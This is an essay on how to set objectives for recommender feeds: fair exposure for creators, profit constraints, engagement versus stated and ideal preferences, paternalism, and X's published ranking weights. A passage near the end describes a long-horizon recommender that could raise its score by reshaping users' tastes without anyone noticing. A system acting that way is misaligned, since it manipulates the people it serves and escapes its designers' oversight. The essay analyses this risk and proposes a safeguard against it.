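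With two items, the loss to users never goes much above 1%, because the rule gives a less relevant item less exposure. When the second item's relevance falls below about 0.50, no ranking can satisfy the rule, because the item gets more than its proportional share of exposure even if it is always ranked second.

Requiring equal exposure can make a ranking much less useful when one group is far less relevant than the other. Singh and Joachims test this rule on six job applicants of nearly equal relevance, three men and three women, with the men slightly ahead. Giving the two groups equal average exposure lowers the ranking's value to employers by only 0.4%. But if the women's relevance were close to zero, the rule would produce the same ranking, and roughly every second applicant near the top would be unsuitable.

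The applicants also illustrate the main reason to want a rule like this. In one version of the example, the men's relevance is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and the women's is 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, so a gap of 0.03 in average relevance becomes a gap of about 0.3 in exposure. The women hardly seem to deserve this, especially since real systems only estimate relevance and could easily be wrong by 0.03.

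Proportional exposure still uses relevance to measure merit. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a related algorithm by Singh and Joachims as giving items only the exposure they "deserve" based on relevance. But Singh and Joachims note that the women's lower scores might come from 3% of employers being prejudiced. A proportional rule would reduce the damage from that prejudice but would still use the resulting scores as a measure of merit.

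### What later work has found

Researchers have since proposed many ways to share exposure, but it is hard to say which is fairest. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three real datasets using a family of inequality measures from welfare economics. A parameter, α, determines whether the measure reacts more to makers with very little exposure or to those with a great deal. The ranking of the methods changed repeatedly as α changed.

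Suppose, for example, that four makers share 40 units of attention. Method A gives them 1, 13, 13 and 13, and method B gives them 6, 6, 6 and 22. At α = 0, which emphasises the bottom, B looks fairer, with an inequality score of 0.19 against A's 0.38. At α = 2, which emphasises the top, A looks fairer, with 0.14 against B's 0.24. A team that reports one inequality score has therefore decided, through its choice of α, whether neglect or dominance is worse, much as the platform with three viewers had to pick the power p.

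Li and colleagues also found that similar levels of total inequality can have different sources. In some cases most of the inequality was between groups of makers, and in others a few makers dominated within each group. A platform could equalise the groups without reducing the inequality within them.

Evidence is mixed on whether treating makers fairly leaves users less satisfied. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that showing niche films to a general audience raises the films' exposure but makes the audience less satisfied. Jaoua and colleagues report more encouraging results for new items, which have no track record, so early luck can matter a great deal. In their simulations, comparing new items in pairs in a planned order made fair outcomes for makers much more likely and kept users satisfied. On film-rating data, however, the method helped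 less when the platform's history was already heavily biased, so it seems easier to treat makers fairly from the start than to correct the bias later.

There is less evidence from live platforms, partly because the effect on creators is hard to isolate. In an ordinary trial, a company changes the feed for some users and compares them with the rest, but the same creator's posts can appear in both groups. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a trial that divided users and creators together so that it could measure the effect on each, though the new system controlled only 2% of exposures. Creators also become more active so gradually that a single experiment could hardly detect the change, so the team used a longer one to measure it.

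### Why even a goal for users must attend to makers

So far, helping makers has left users somewhat worse off. *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google, shows that ignoring makers can hurt users more, using an example with only two makers and eight users.

Five users prefer maker A and three prefer maker B. Either maker leaves if it gets fewer than four users in a given period. An ordinary recommender sends everyone to their favourite, so A gets five users, B gets three, and B leaves. The system then has to send all eight users to A, and B's three fans are much worse off.

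Now suppose one of A's five fans likes B almost as much. If the system sends that user to B, each maker has four users and both stay. The original example has no utilities, so let a favourite be worth 10 to each user, let A be worth 3 to B's fans, and let B be worth 9 to the user who moves. The users' total welfare is then:

| | First period | Each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite | 80 | 59 |
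| One user goes to B | 79 | 79 |

Users are ahead by the end of the second period, and at no point did we have to care about B.

Boutilier and colleagues say that this leaves the user who moves and A slightly worse off. For A, the size of the loss depends on the comparison. A keeps four of its original five users, but without the policy it would have had all eight after B left, so the policy halves A's eventual audience.

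The example is deliberately simple. Real makers have other platforms to go to and don't leave at a known threshold, and a company can only guess at what users want. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a longer version of the paper, points out that if a platform asked makers how many viewers they needed to stay, each would have a reason to exaggerate, though not so much that the platform gave up on them.

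### Choosing the rule for the whole system

Saving B happened to raise the total, but it won't always, so the designer needs what Boutilier and colleagues call a social choice function. This serves the same purpose as the social welfare function in the three-viewer example, but it can cover makers and other parties as well as users.

Now suppose that seven users prefer A and only one prefers B. To keep B, the system must move three of A's fans to B, which is worth 6 to each of them. Keeping B gives users a total of 68, and letting B go gives them 73. A rule that adds up users' welfare therefore lets B go. A rule that favours the worst-off user keeps B, because the lowest score is then 6 instead of 3. Boutilier and colleagues also discuss limits on regret, which cap how much anyone may lose compared with some default policy. If the default is to show everyone their favourite, and nobody may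 lose more than 2 from it in the long run, the system must let B go.

Some goals don't reduce to anyone's utility. Society may lose something that no individual user misses if two groups never encounter each other's views on an important political question, and the rule can include a penalty for that. Boutilier and colleagues see no problem, however, if one group hears only electronic dance music and another only indie folk. They also give two reasons not to spread attention too evenly. One maker with a large budget may produce something that ten makers with a tenth of the budget each could not, and a few very popular works can help hold a community together.

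De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, show how the choice between fairness rules can matter. In their example, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. Nearly everyone in the large groups likes Creator 1. The small group likes Creator 2, whom one of the large groups also likes a little, and almost nobody wants Creator 3. Creators tend to leave if they get less than 10% of all exposure. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, Creator 2 reaches only 10 of the 210 users and is likely to leave. The small group's satisfaction then falls from 0.9 to 0.2 per person.

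Guaranteeing every creator a minimum exposure keeps Creator 2, but it also forces the system to show people Creator 3. In this example, De Pasquale and colleagues prefer a minimum that rises with the demand for each creator's work, which keeps Creator 2 and gives Creator 3 almost no exposure.

If we treat 10% as a firm cut-off in De Pasquale and colleagues' example, a creator needs 21 users. Users' total satisfaction is then 182 if Creator 2 leaves, about 183 under the demand-based minimum, and about 165 under the equal minimum, which also requires the system to find 21 users for Creator 3. The equal minimum therefore leaves users as a whole worse off than doing nothing, although the small group does much better. De Pasquale and colleagues don't dismiss it entirely, because Creator 3 might be the only source of some viewpoint or might improve with practice.

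### Do makers have a claim of their own?

In the ecosystem model, we can treat makers purely as a means of serving users. Boutilier and colleagues imagine the extreme case, in which an all-powerful recommender moves makers to wherever users would benefit most, much as a planner chooses sites for warehouses. They reject this as an objective, partly because it ignores what makers put into their work and what they get from it.

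The two views lead to different recommendations when a maker would never leave. Suppose B loves the work and would carry on with no audience. If makers matter only as a means, the platform no longer has a reason to send B the borderline user, so B gets fewer viewers than someone who threatened to quit, because B is loyal. Many people would find that unfair even if no user lost anything.

However, a claim to attention is a claim on other people's time. Creator 3 may work hard and need the money, but that doesn't oblige 21 people to watch something they dislike. The case for sharing exposure also need not rest on any claim by makers. The archive Monasterium.net holds over 685,000 medieval charters, whose writers are long dead. In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025), 25 experts in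 focus groups disagreed about whether the archive should represent its collections equally or highlight the best items. One argument for equal representation was about users: researchers make their best finds where they don't expect them.

I think the most defensible position is that makers have a claim to fair treatment but not to an audience. Two makers whose work is about equally good for users should have about equal chances of being seen, and a platform that departs from this should have a reason. This supports something like the 53% rule, which makes results almost no worse for users, but not a guaranteed minimum for everyone. The claim is stronger when more is at stake. Singh and Joachims similarly say that we may not want to give strong rights to books in a library search, but that ranking people for a job is different.

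### Where the platform's profit belongs

Milano and colleagues list the platform as a stakeholder, as do Burke and colleagues. Its owners and staff are people whose interests count, and the service can't help anyone if it goes bankrupt. Listing the platform also makes its influence visible. Spotify says that it puts listener satisfaction first but that commercial considerations, including the cost of content, may influence recommendations. Burke and colleagues found this statement at the bottom of a help page, and they call such openness rare.

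But including profit in the objective is very different from requiring a minimum profit. Suppose one design is worth 100 to users and earns the company 10, and another is worth 95 to users and earns 20. The company needs to earn 8 to keep going. If profit counts equally in the sum, the second design wins by 115 to 110. If profit only has to reach 8, both designs qualify and the first wins because it is worth more to users. A large enough profit can justify any loss to users when it counts in the sum, whereas a minimum justifies only the losses needed to reach it.

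Shareholders' welfare matters as much as anybody else's, so the objective should include how much the money benefits them. An extra dollar may do less good for a wealthy investor than for a struggling musician, and Dworczak's welfare weights can express that kind of judgement. A profit objective weights the two dollars equally. In Li's terms, a company's refusal to run an unprofitable design limits which designs are available, but doesn't show which of them is best.

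Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform whose only objective is profit. It earns money by showing advertisements and attracts makers by giving them viewers. To motivate a maker, it sometimes shows people that maker's content even when it isn't worth their time. Chen, Li and Preuss call this an attention subsidy, and the user who went to B in the earlier example gave a small one. Makers below a certain level of ability get no viewers, while those just above it get a substantial number.

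If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued good content, it would choose the same content as a planner who cared only about viewers. It would make viewers as well off as it could, then take back the whole gain by showing them advertisements. Real platforms don't know viewers' tastes perfectly, so viewers keep some of the gain. These platforms then give too little weight to benefits they can't turn into revenue, which can distort both what people make and what they see.

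A designer inside the company may be unable to remove profit from the decision, but can still ask the company to state the minimum profit it requires. The designer can then rank the designs that meet this minimum by what they do for everyone else. The company could still set the minimum very high, and outsiders could judge whether it was reasonable only if the company published it.

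## Deciding what counts as good for the user of a feed

Even a designer who has set a minimum profit and decided how much makers count still has to decide what it means to serve a user well. For example, a nurse gets home at eleven and watches forty minutes of kitchen renovation videos. Her viewing time suggests that she wanted them. If someone had asked her at dinner, she would have said she wanted some news and an early night. If she listed what matters most in her life, she would put caring for people near the top and wouldn't mention kitchens. The next afternoon she is tired and wishes she had gone to bed instead.

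A designer could use any of these facts to measure what was good for her, and they disagree.

| Measure of the user's good | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | People do what is good for them | Habit, anger and impulse also produce clicks and viewing time |
| Stated preferences | People know what they want to see and report it honestly | Few people answer, and some ask for what they think they ought to want |
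| Values | A good feed reflects what a person thinks matters in life | A broad value rarely determines which post to show |
| Later well-being | A feed is good if the user's life goes better afterwards | The results arrive late, and nobody can trace them to one post |

Economists call a preference that we infer from what someone does a revealed preference, and one that the person reports a stated preference.

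### What behaviour shows

Users' behaviour is evidence of what is good for them, and it can differ from what they say. Many people say they want documentaries but never finish one. Platforms also have a commercial reason to rely on behaviour. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) observes that in experiments, users whose feeds ranked posts by predicted engagement spent more time on the platform and kept returning at a higher rate than users with chronological feeds. Someone who returns for months is presumably getting something out of the platform, so continued use is stronger evidence of benefit than a single click.

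People also return to things they are addicted to, such as cigarettes, so a user's return to a feed doesn't by itself show that the feed is good for her. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences mix a person's values with everything else that affects her choices, including impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships leaves the same record whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure, and collecting more records of the same kind won't show which is true.

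### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what can happen when a platform treats behaviour as preference. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, the same inference would probably be right.

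The platform in their model is as well-meaning as the host. It aims only at users' welfare, but it can observe only what users do. Each user has two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if that item tempts it, the user has moved on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to stop. The model needs four quantities:

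- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she wants to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. So:

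expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If her expected welfare would be negative, she foresees this and stays away.

For a small example, let W = 1 and v = 2.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

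If a company started with the ordinary feed and tried each of the next two, it would see viewing rise from five items to eight both times. It would count the two changes as equally successful, even though one made the user better off by 3 and the other made her worse off by 3.

If the company then made the feed still harder to stop, viewing would climb to ten items and then drop suddenly to zero, because the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only p, the value of p that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit. They think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

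More tempting items can also be more valuable. Suppose the average value of an item is 2 + p instead of 2. With q still at 0.8, the user's welfare climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises from zero to 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where viewing peaks at between 14 and 15 items. Viewing and welfare therefore rise together until p reaches 0.55, after which viewing keeps rising while welfare falls. The company can't tell from viewing alone which of these ranges it is in.

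Removing the profit motive wouldn't solve this, because the platform in the model doesn't have one. A public broadcaster that ranked its programmes by viewing time could make the same mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues take a side on the moral question by treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so the impulsive self's enjoyment counts for nothing. The mathematics cannot determine whether to count that enjoyment, but the choice can change which feed is better for the user. In the harder-to-stop feed, she watches three extra items, each of which lowers her welfare by 1 under their assumption, leaving it at 2. If we count half a unit of enjoyment from each, her welfare rises to 3.5, still below the ordinary feed's 5. If we count more than one unit from each, the harder-to-stop feed becomes better for her than the ordinary one.

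The model also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app. If that were true, a user's return would be good evidence that she gains something, but not of how much, since she would return to any of the first three feeds in the table. Many people open apps out of habit, which weakens even this evidence.

### Asking people what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet,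 including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, readers rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary). They rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices, by 0.17 standard deviations.

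Milli and colleagues then built each person a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. Ranking by stated preference may therefore favour a user's own side.

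The result from Milli and colleagues counts against the hope that people will be fair-minded when they reflect. They contrast it with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case giving people time to think won't remove it.

The result comes from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so users might welcome polite tweets from opponents if the pool had more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents. This made the feed much less hostile and avoided the extra exposure to the user's own side. But the tie-break is the designer's preference, and users hadn't asked for it.

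People can also report what they would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then gave 6,488 new participants one article each, chosen by one of the models or at random. The two models picked different articles for 2,504 of the participants who got a model's choice. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences a paternity scandal.

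| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the article, whether or not they had chosen it. That could have distorted the results, but Khambatta and colleagues found the same differences among those who chose to read and those who didn't. A harder problem is that people answered straight after reading. Someone may feel better off because she has just behaved like the person she hopes to be, and the experiment didn't track whether anyone's finances improved.

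Companies could ask users what they want more often than they do. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham and colleagues report on a day-long workshop where 18 people from universities, an institute and seven major platforms discussed what had worked. They concluded that platforms that rank by engagement can retain more users if they also measure quality and ask people whether they want to see particular posts. The main obstacles were practical, including scarce or poor-quality data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, likewise says that surveys are far from pervasive in recommendation.

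This is encouraging, because it suggests that asking users what they want doesn't always drive them away. But success is still measured by retention, so a survey question that led the nurse to spend fewer evenings on the app would look like a failure, even if she was pleased with the result.

### Ranking by a person's values

Nobody can answer a question about every post, but people can describe what they care about in general once and leave the system to apply it. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence, defines values as beliefs about desirable end states. Recent work on feeds mostly uses a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory researchers have tested in many cultures. It has nineteen basic values in four groups, paraphrased here in ordinary words:

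| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Freedom of thought, freedom of action, excitement, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal safety, a stable society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Being dependable, caring for those close to you, concern for everyone, protecting nature, tolerance |

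Pleasure, reputation and humility sit on the borders between groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement are broadly individualist, while conservation (preserving order and custom) and self-transcendence are broadly collectivist. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so that neighbours tend to go together and opposites tend to conflict. For example, someone who values tradition highly will often value excitement less.

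Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used the list to study 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values, and a browser extension collected their "For You" feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

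They compared these results with users' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.302, with no difference between the parties. But the values the algorithm amplified were slightly negatively correlated with users' own, at −0.150, and the mismatch was much larger for Democrats.

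| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a replication, the figure for amplified values was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence for a gap between the parties therefore looks stronger than the evidence that the algorithm worked against everyone's values.

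Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post could therefore get more posts like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and they recorded only 961 actions, perhaps 65 of them replies, by 149 people. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, showed the opposite.

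X has since changed the weighting, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as confirming that angry replies had brought people more of the same content. He said the company had recently increased the weight on predicted replies fifteenfold when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut "ragebait" by about a factor of ten. The change matters because replies to friends and replies to infuriating strangers are recorded as the same event, even though they are evidence of very different preferences.

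A negative correlation still doesn't prove that the feed was bad for anyone. Someone may reply to a false post about vaccines because she cares about other people's health. Her reply counts as engagement with content that conflicts with her values, even though she is acting on them. A person who cares about tolerance may need to see some intolerance to know what is happening in her town. The labels measure which values a post expresses, so ranking by them would tend to show her posts that praise tolerance. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds of this kind could become "value echo chambers", though he also guessed that many people care about seeing a diverse set of content.

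Ranking by these values would at least produce a different feed from ranking by engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people set weights on the values and ranked their feeds by them, the new order had no correlation with the engagement order.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, look more closely at how people weigh values against each other, using a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Of the 38 who passed the screening questions, 34 showed a gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, and the final study used 20 of these. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they blamed the algorithm for putting engagement first.

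Kim and colleagues then asked the participants to build a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds scored higher on quality than one that maximised engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. The participants prioritised trustworthiness and diversity, but also kept some posts because the imaginary person would find them relevant or entertaining. They adjusted the balance to that person's social circumstances, which would be hard to do with a fixed list of nineteen weights.

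### Measuring well-being later

A designer could instead look directly at whether people's lives go better. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies a version of this to outings. One of its rules recommends a restaurant only if the visit will probably be worth the time and money. Another recommends it only if the user is unlikely to miss something much better. If the visit would be worth 3 after subtracting the time and money spent, and the café next door would be worth 5, the restaurant passes the first rule but may fail the second. When no option passes, the system recommends nothing.

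Most feeds have no way to recommend that the user stop. They rank the available items, so something always comes first, even if every item is a poor choice. If the best thing for a nurse watching videos at half past eleven is to go to sleep, a ranking of videos can't include that option.

We cannot observe what would have happened if a system had recommended something else, so the paper on outings tests its rules on simulated travellers. For a feed, a life-satisfaction survey taken a month later would reflect thousands of posts, along with the user's job, health and family. A company could use such surveys to compare two whole designs across many users, but not to choose the next post. Later well-being is therefore better suited to checking an objective than to replacing it.

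It also matters what the company means by well-being. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the tweets the algorithm chose, but also happier. Someone would have to decide how to weigh those feelings against each other. A measure of mood alone would penalize showing people news of a flood, even if they were glad to know about it and sent money. Stanford HAI adds that engagement, surveys and well-being measures all focus on the individual, so they can fail to capture a feed's effects on everyone else.

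### The charge of paternalism

Any objective other than engagement is open to the complaint that the designer is deciding what is good for adults who have already shown what they like. This is a charge of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good, usually because one thinks they will choose badly. A feed that tried to get the nurse to go to bed would face this charge because she hadn't asked it to.

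One response is that the company already made a choice for the user when it ranked her feed by engagement. She never agreed that a reply should count up to 27 times as much as a like, and the company didn't ask her when it changed the weight. A feed has to show posts in some order, and that order affects what she chooses, so the designer has no uninfluenced choice of hers to respect.

This reply shows that engagement isn't neutral, but not that every objective is equally respectful. A company that ranks by clicks may be greedy or careless, but it doesn't treat the nurse as incapable of running her own life, the way a company does when it secretly hides the renovation videos because she would be better off asleep.

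How paternalistic a recommender system is depends partly on whose idea of the good it uses. Khambatta and colleagues point out that an ordinary nudge, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, requires someone to decide what is best for people in general. Their system instead learned what each person ideally wanted. This removes much of the paternalism but not all of it, because the designer still decided that ideals should take priority over actual wants. Users also got articles they enjoyed less.

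Edelman and colleagues explain why some judgement of this kind always remains. Economists have tried to correct revealed preferences by leaving out choices that people make under addiction, or by asking what they would want with full information. But someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information is enough. The preferences don't contain the answers, so they have to come from a moral view about what makes a choice somebody's own.

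People's ideals are not always wiser than their wants. The nurse may have a good reason to look at kitchens after a twelve-hour shift, and her answer at dinner may mostly reflect how a responsible adult is supposed to sound. Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose for an imaginary person, partly to reduce the pressure to sound responsible. But people may choose more improving material for someone else than they would want for themselves.

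The objection is weakest when the user has given an instruction. If the nurse tells the app at dinner to stop at half past eleven, it frustrates her wish at that moment by stopping, but she authorized it. The objection is strongest when the company secretly acts on its own theory of what is good for her. Most real cases fall in between, and in those it helps if she can see that the company isn't following her clicks, understand why, and still find the kitchens if she looks for them.

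### When the feed changes what people want

A feed can also change the nurse's preferences, which so far have conflicted but stayed the same. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned some users to X's algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Those users adopted more conservative priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching other users from that feed to a chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The algorithm can therefore partly shape even the list of accounts a user follows, which looks like a deliberate statement of what she wants. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem with using a chronological feed as their baseline.

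Suppose that in January a viewer values an evening of documentaries at 6 and an evening of celebrity gossip at 4. If the feed shows her documentaries all year, her tastes stay the same. If it shows her gossip, then by December she values gossip at 9 and documentaries at 2.

| | January tastes | December tastes after documentaries | December tastes after gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 6 | 6 | 2 |
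| Gossip | 4 | 4 | 9 |

A viewer who is shown either documentaries or gossip for a year ends up glad that she got whichever one she was shown, but she is happier with her feed if it was gossip. A designer who wants to satisfy her preferences therefore first has to choose between the preferences that each feed would produce.

Using her January tastes would protect her from manipulation, but it would also rule out most of education. If the feed had taught her to like opera instead of gossip, with every number unchanged, many people would think it had done her a favour. Using her December tastes is worse, because it rewards the system for making her easy to please. If gossip is plentiful and easy to supply, the system can satisfy her most quickly by teaching her to want it.

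Edelman and colleagues would look at how the change came about. They distinguish a person who reconsiders what is important, and would endorse the result on reflection, from one whose values drift because of outside pressure or manipulation. This explains why opera seems different, if she came to love it by listening closely and understanding more. But her endorsement in December is weak evidence by itself, because the feed may have changed the standards by which she judges. It is more informative to ask whether she would have agreed in January if she had known what the feed would do and how, and whether the change would last once she found out.

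A longer-term objective can increase the danger that a recommender system will change its users' tastes to raise its own score. A system that predicts only the next click may alter tastes by accident, but its objective does not reward planning to do so. A system that maximises satisfaction over a whole year can score much higher by changing what users like, and it may do so in ways that nobody at the company intended or would notice. So a designer who, for good reasons, replaces clicks with a later measure of well-being also rewards the system for changing the people it measures. One safeguard is to judge each design by the tastes users had before it reached them, and to give it credit for changing those tastes only when users asked for the change, as someone does when she signs up to learn about opera.

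## Combining several values in one ranking score

A feed's designer may care about what users enjoy now, what they will later be glad they saw, whether creators get a fair chance and how much abuse people see, but the feed has to show posts in a single order. Platforms usually rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted user responses. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), which describes work at Pinterest, many companies choose the weights through repeated experiments and then apply the same ones to everyone for long periods.

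### The weights X published

X added the working weights for its "For You" feed to its public code on 13 August 2026. Twitter had published an earlier set in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first such formula from any major platform. The 2023 figures are now out of date. For example, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that the weight on a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the new weights, including these:

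| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, counts about sixty predictions in the full formula, although Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counted 31 scores in December. One term adds 0.004 for each second the viewer is expected to spend on the post, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. Narayanan was glad to find no such term in 2023, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share.

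Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Social Media Today described the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weights for a report and a like are 234 and 0.5 in size. X added a comment to the code the day after the release to correct this. As Antipov explains, a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. On average, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

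The ratio of 468 still affects how posts are ranked for each viewer. If the probability that she will report a post rises by 0.001, the probability that she will like it has to rise by 0.468 to keep the post's score the same. X may have chosen the weight to correct for how rare reports are, but it also determines how much of viewers' enjoyment X will give up to avoid upsetting someone.

### What a reply weight of 5 means

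Take two posts that might appear in the same person's feed. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are X's from August.

| | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, probability | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.0005 | |
| Post A, after weighting | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0 | −0.117 | 0.193 |
| Post B, probability | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 | |
| Post B, after weighting | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.170 |

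Post A ranks higher, almost entirely because of replies. If w is the weight on a reply, A scores 0.06w − 0.107 and B scores 0.01w + 0.12. The two scores are equal when w is about 4.5, so at a weight of 4 the feed would put B first.

Suppose that 10,000 people with the same predictions see both posts. A should get 500 more replies than B and five more reports. B should get 1,000 more likes, and 30 more people should copy its link. An engineer who sets the weight on replies at 5 instead of 4 has decided that A's extra replies are worth more than B's extra likes and link copies plus the harm of the five extra reports, while one who chooses 4 has decided that they are worth less. The data would not show that either engineer had made a mistake.

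The number also doesn't distinguish between kinds of reply. If Epstein and colleagues are right about annoyed replies, a high weight on replies rewards annoying posts. Li and Gao instead class replies as thoughtful, because a person has to read the post and write something. Each description fits some replies, and the 0.06 could consist of either kind. The formula also leaves out how replies affect the author and other readers, except to the extent that X can predict the viewer's own reaction.

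X has tried to separate good conversation from bad by changing the weight on predicted replies in particular cases. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that when two people follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 20 instead of 5. This seems to be the change that X's former head of product described as fifteenfold, although it is only fourfold. If replies to both posts had a weight of 20, A would beat B by 1.093 to 0.320. Mick reports that X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies and that, according to its documentation, predicted replies to them won't count. Under that rule, A's score would drop to −0.107 if it were labelled, but Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active.

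Other weights have also changed. By early December a like had a weight of 0.708, according to Mick, and the penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps from 43.2 to 55.72. If the weight for an ordinary reply was still 5, A and B would have had almost equal scores, 0.197 and 0.195.

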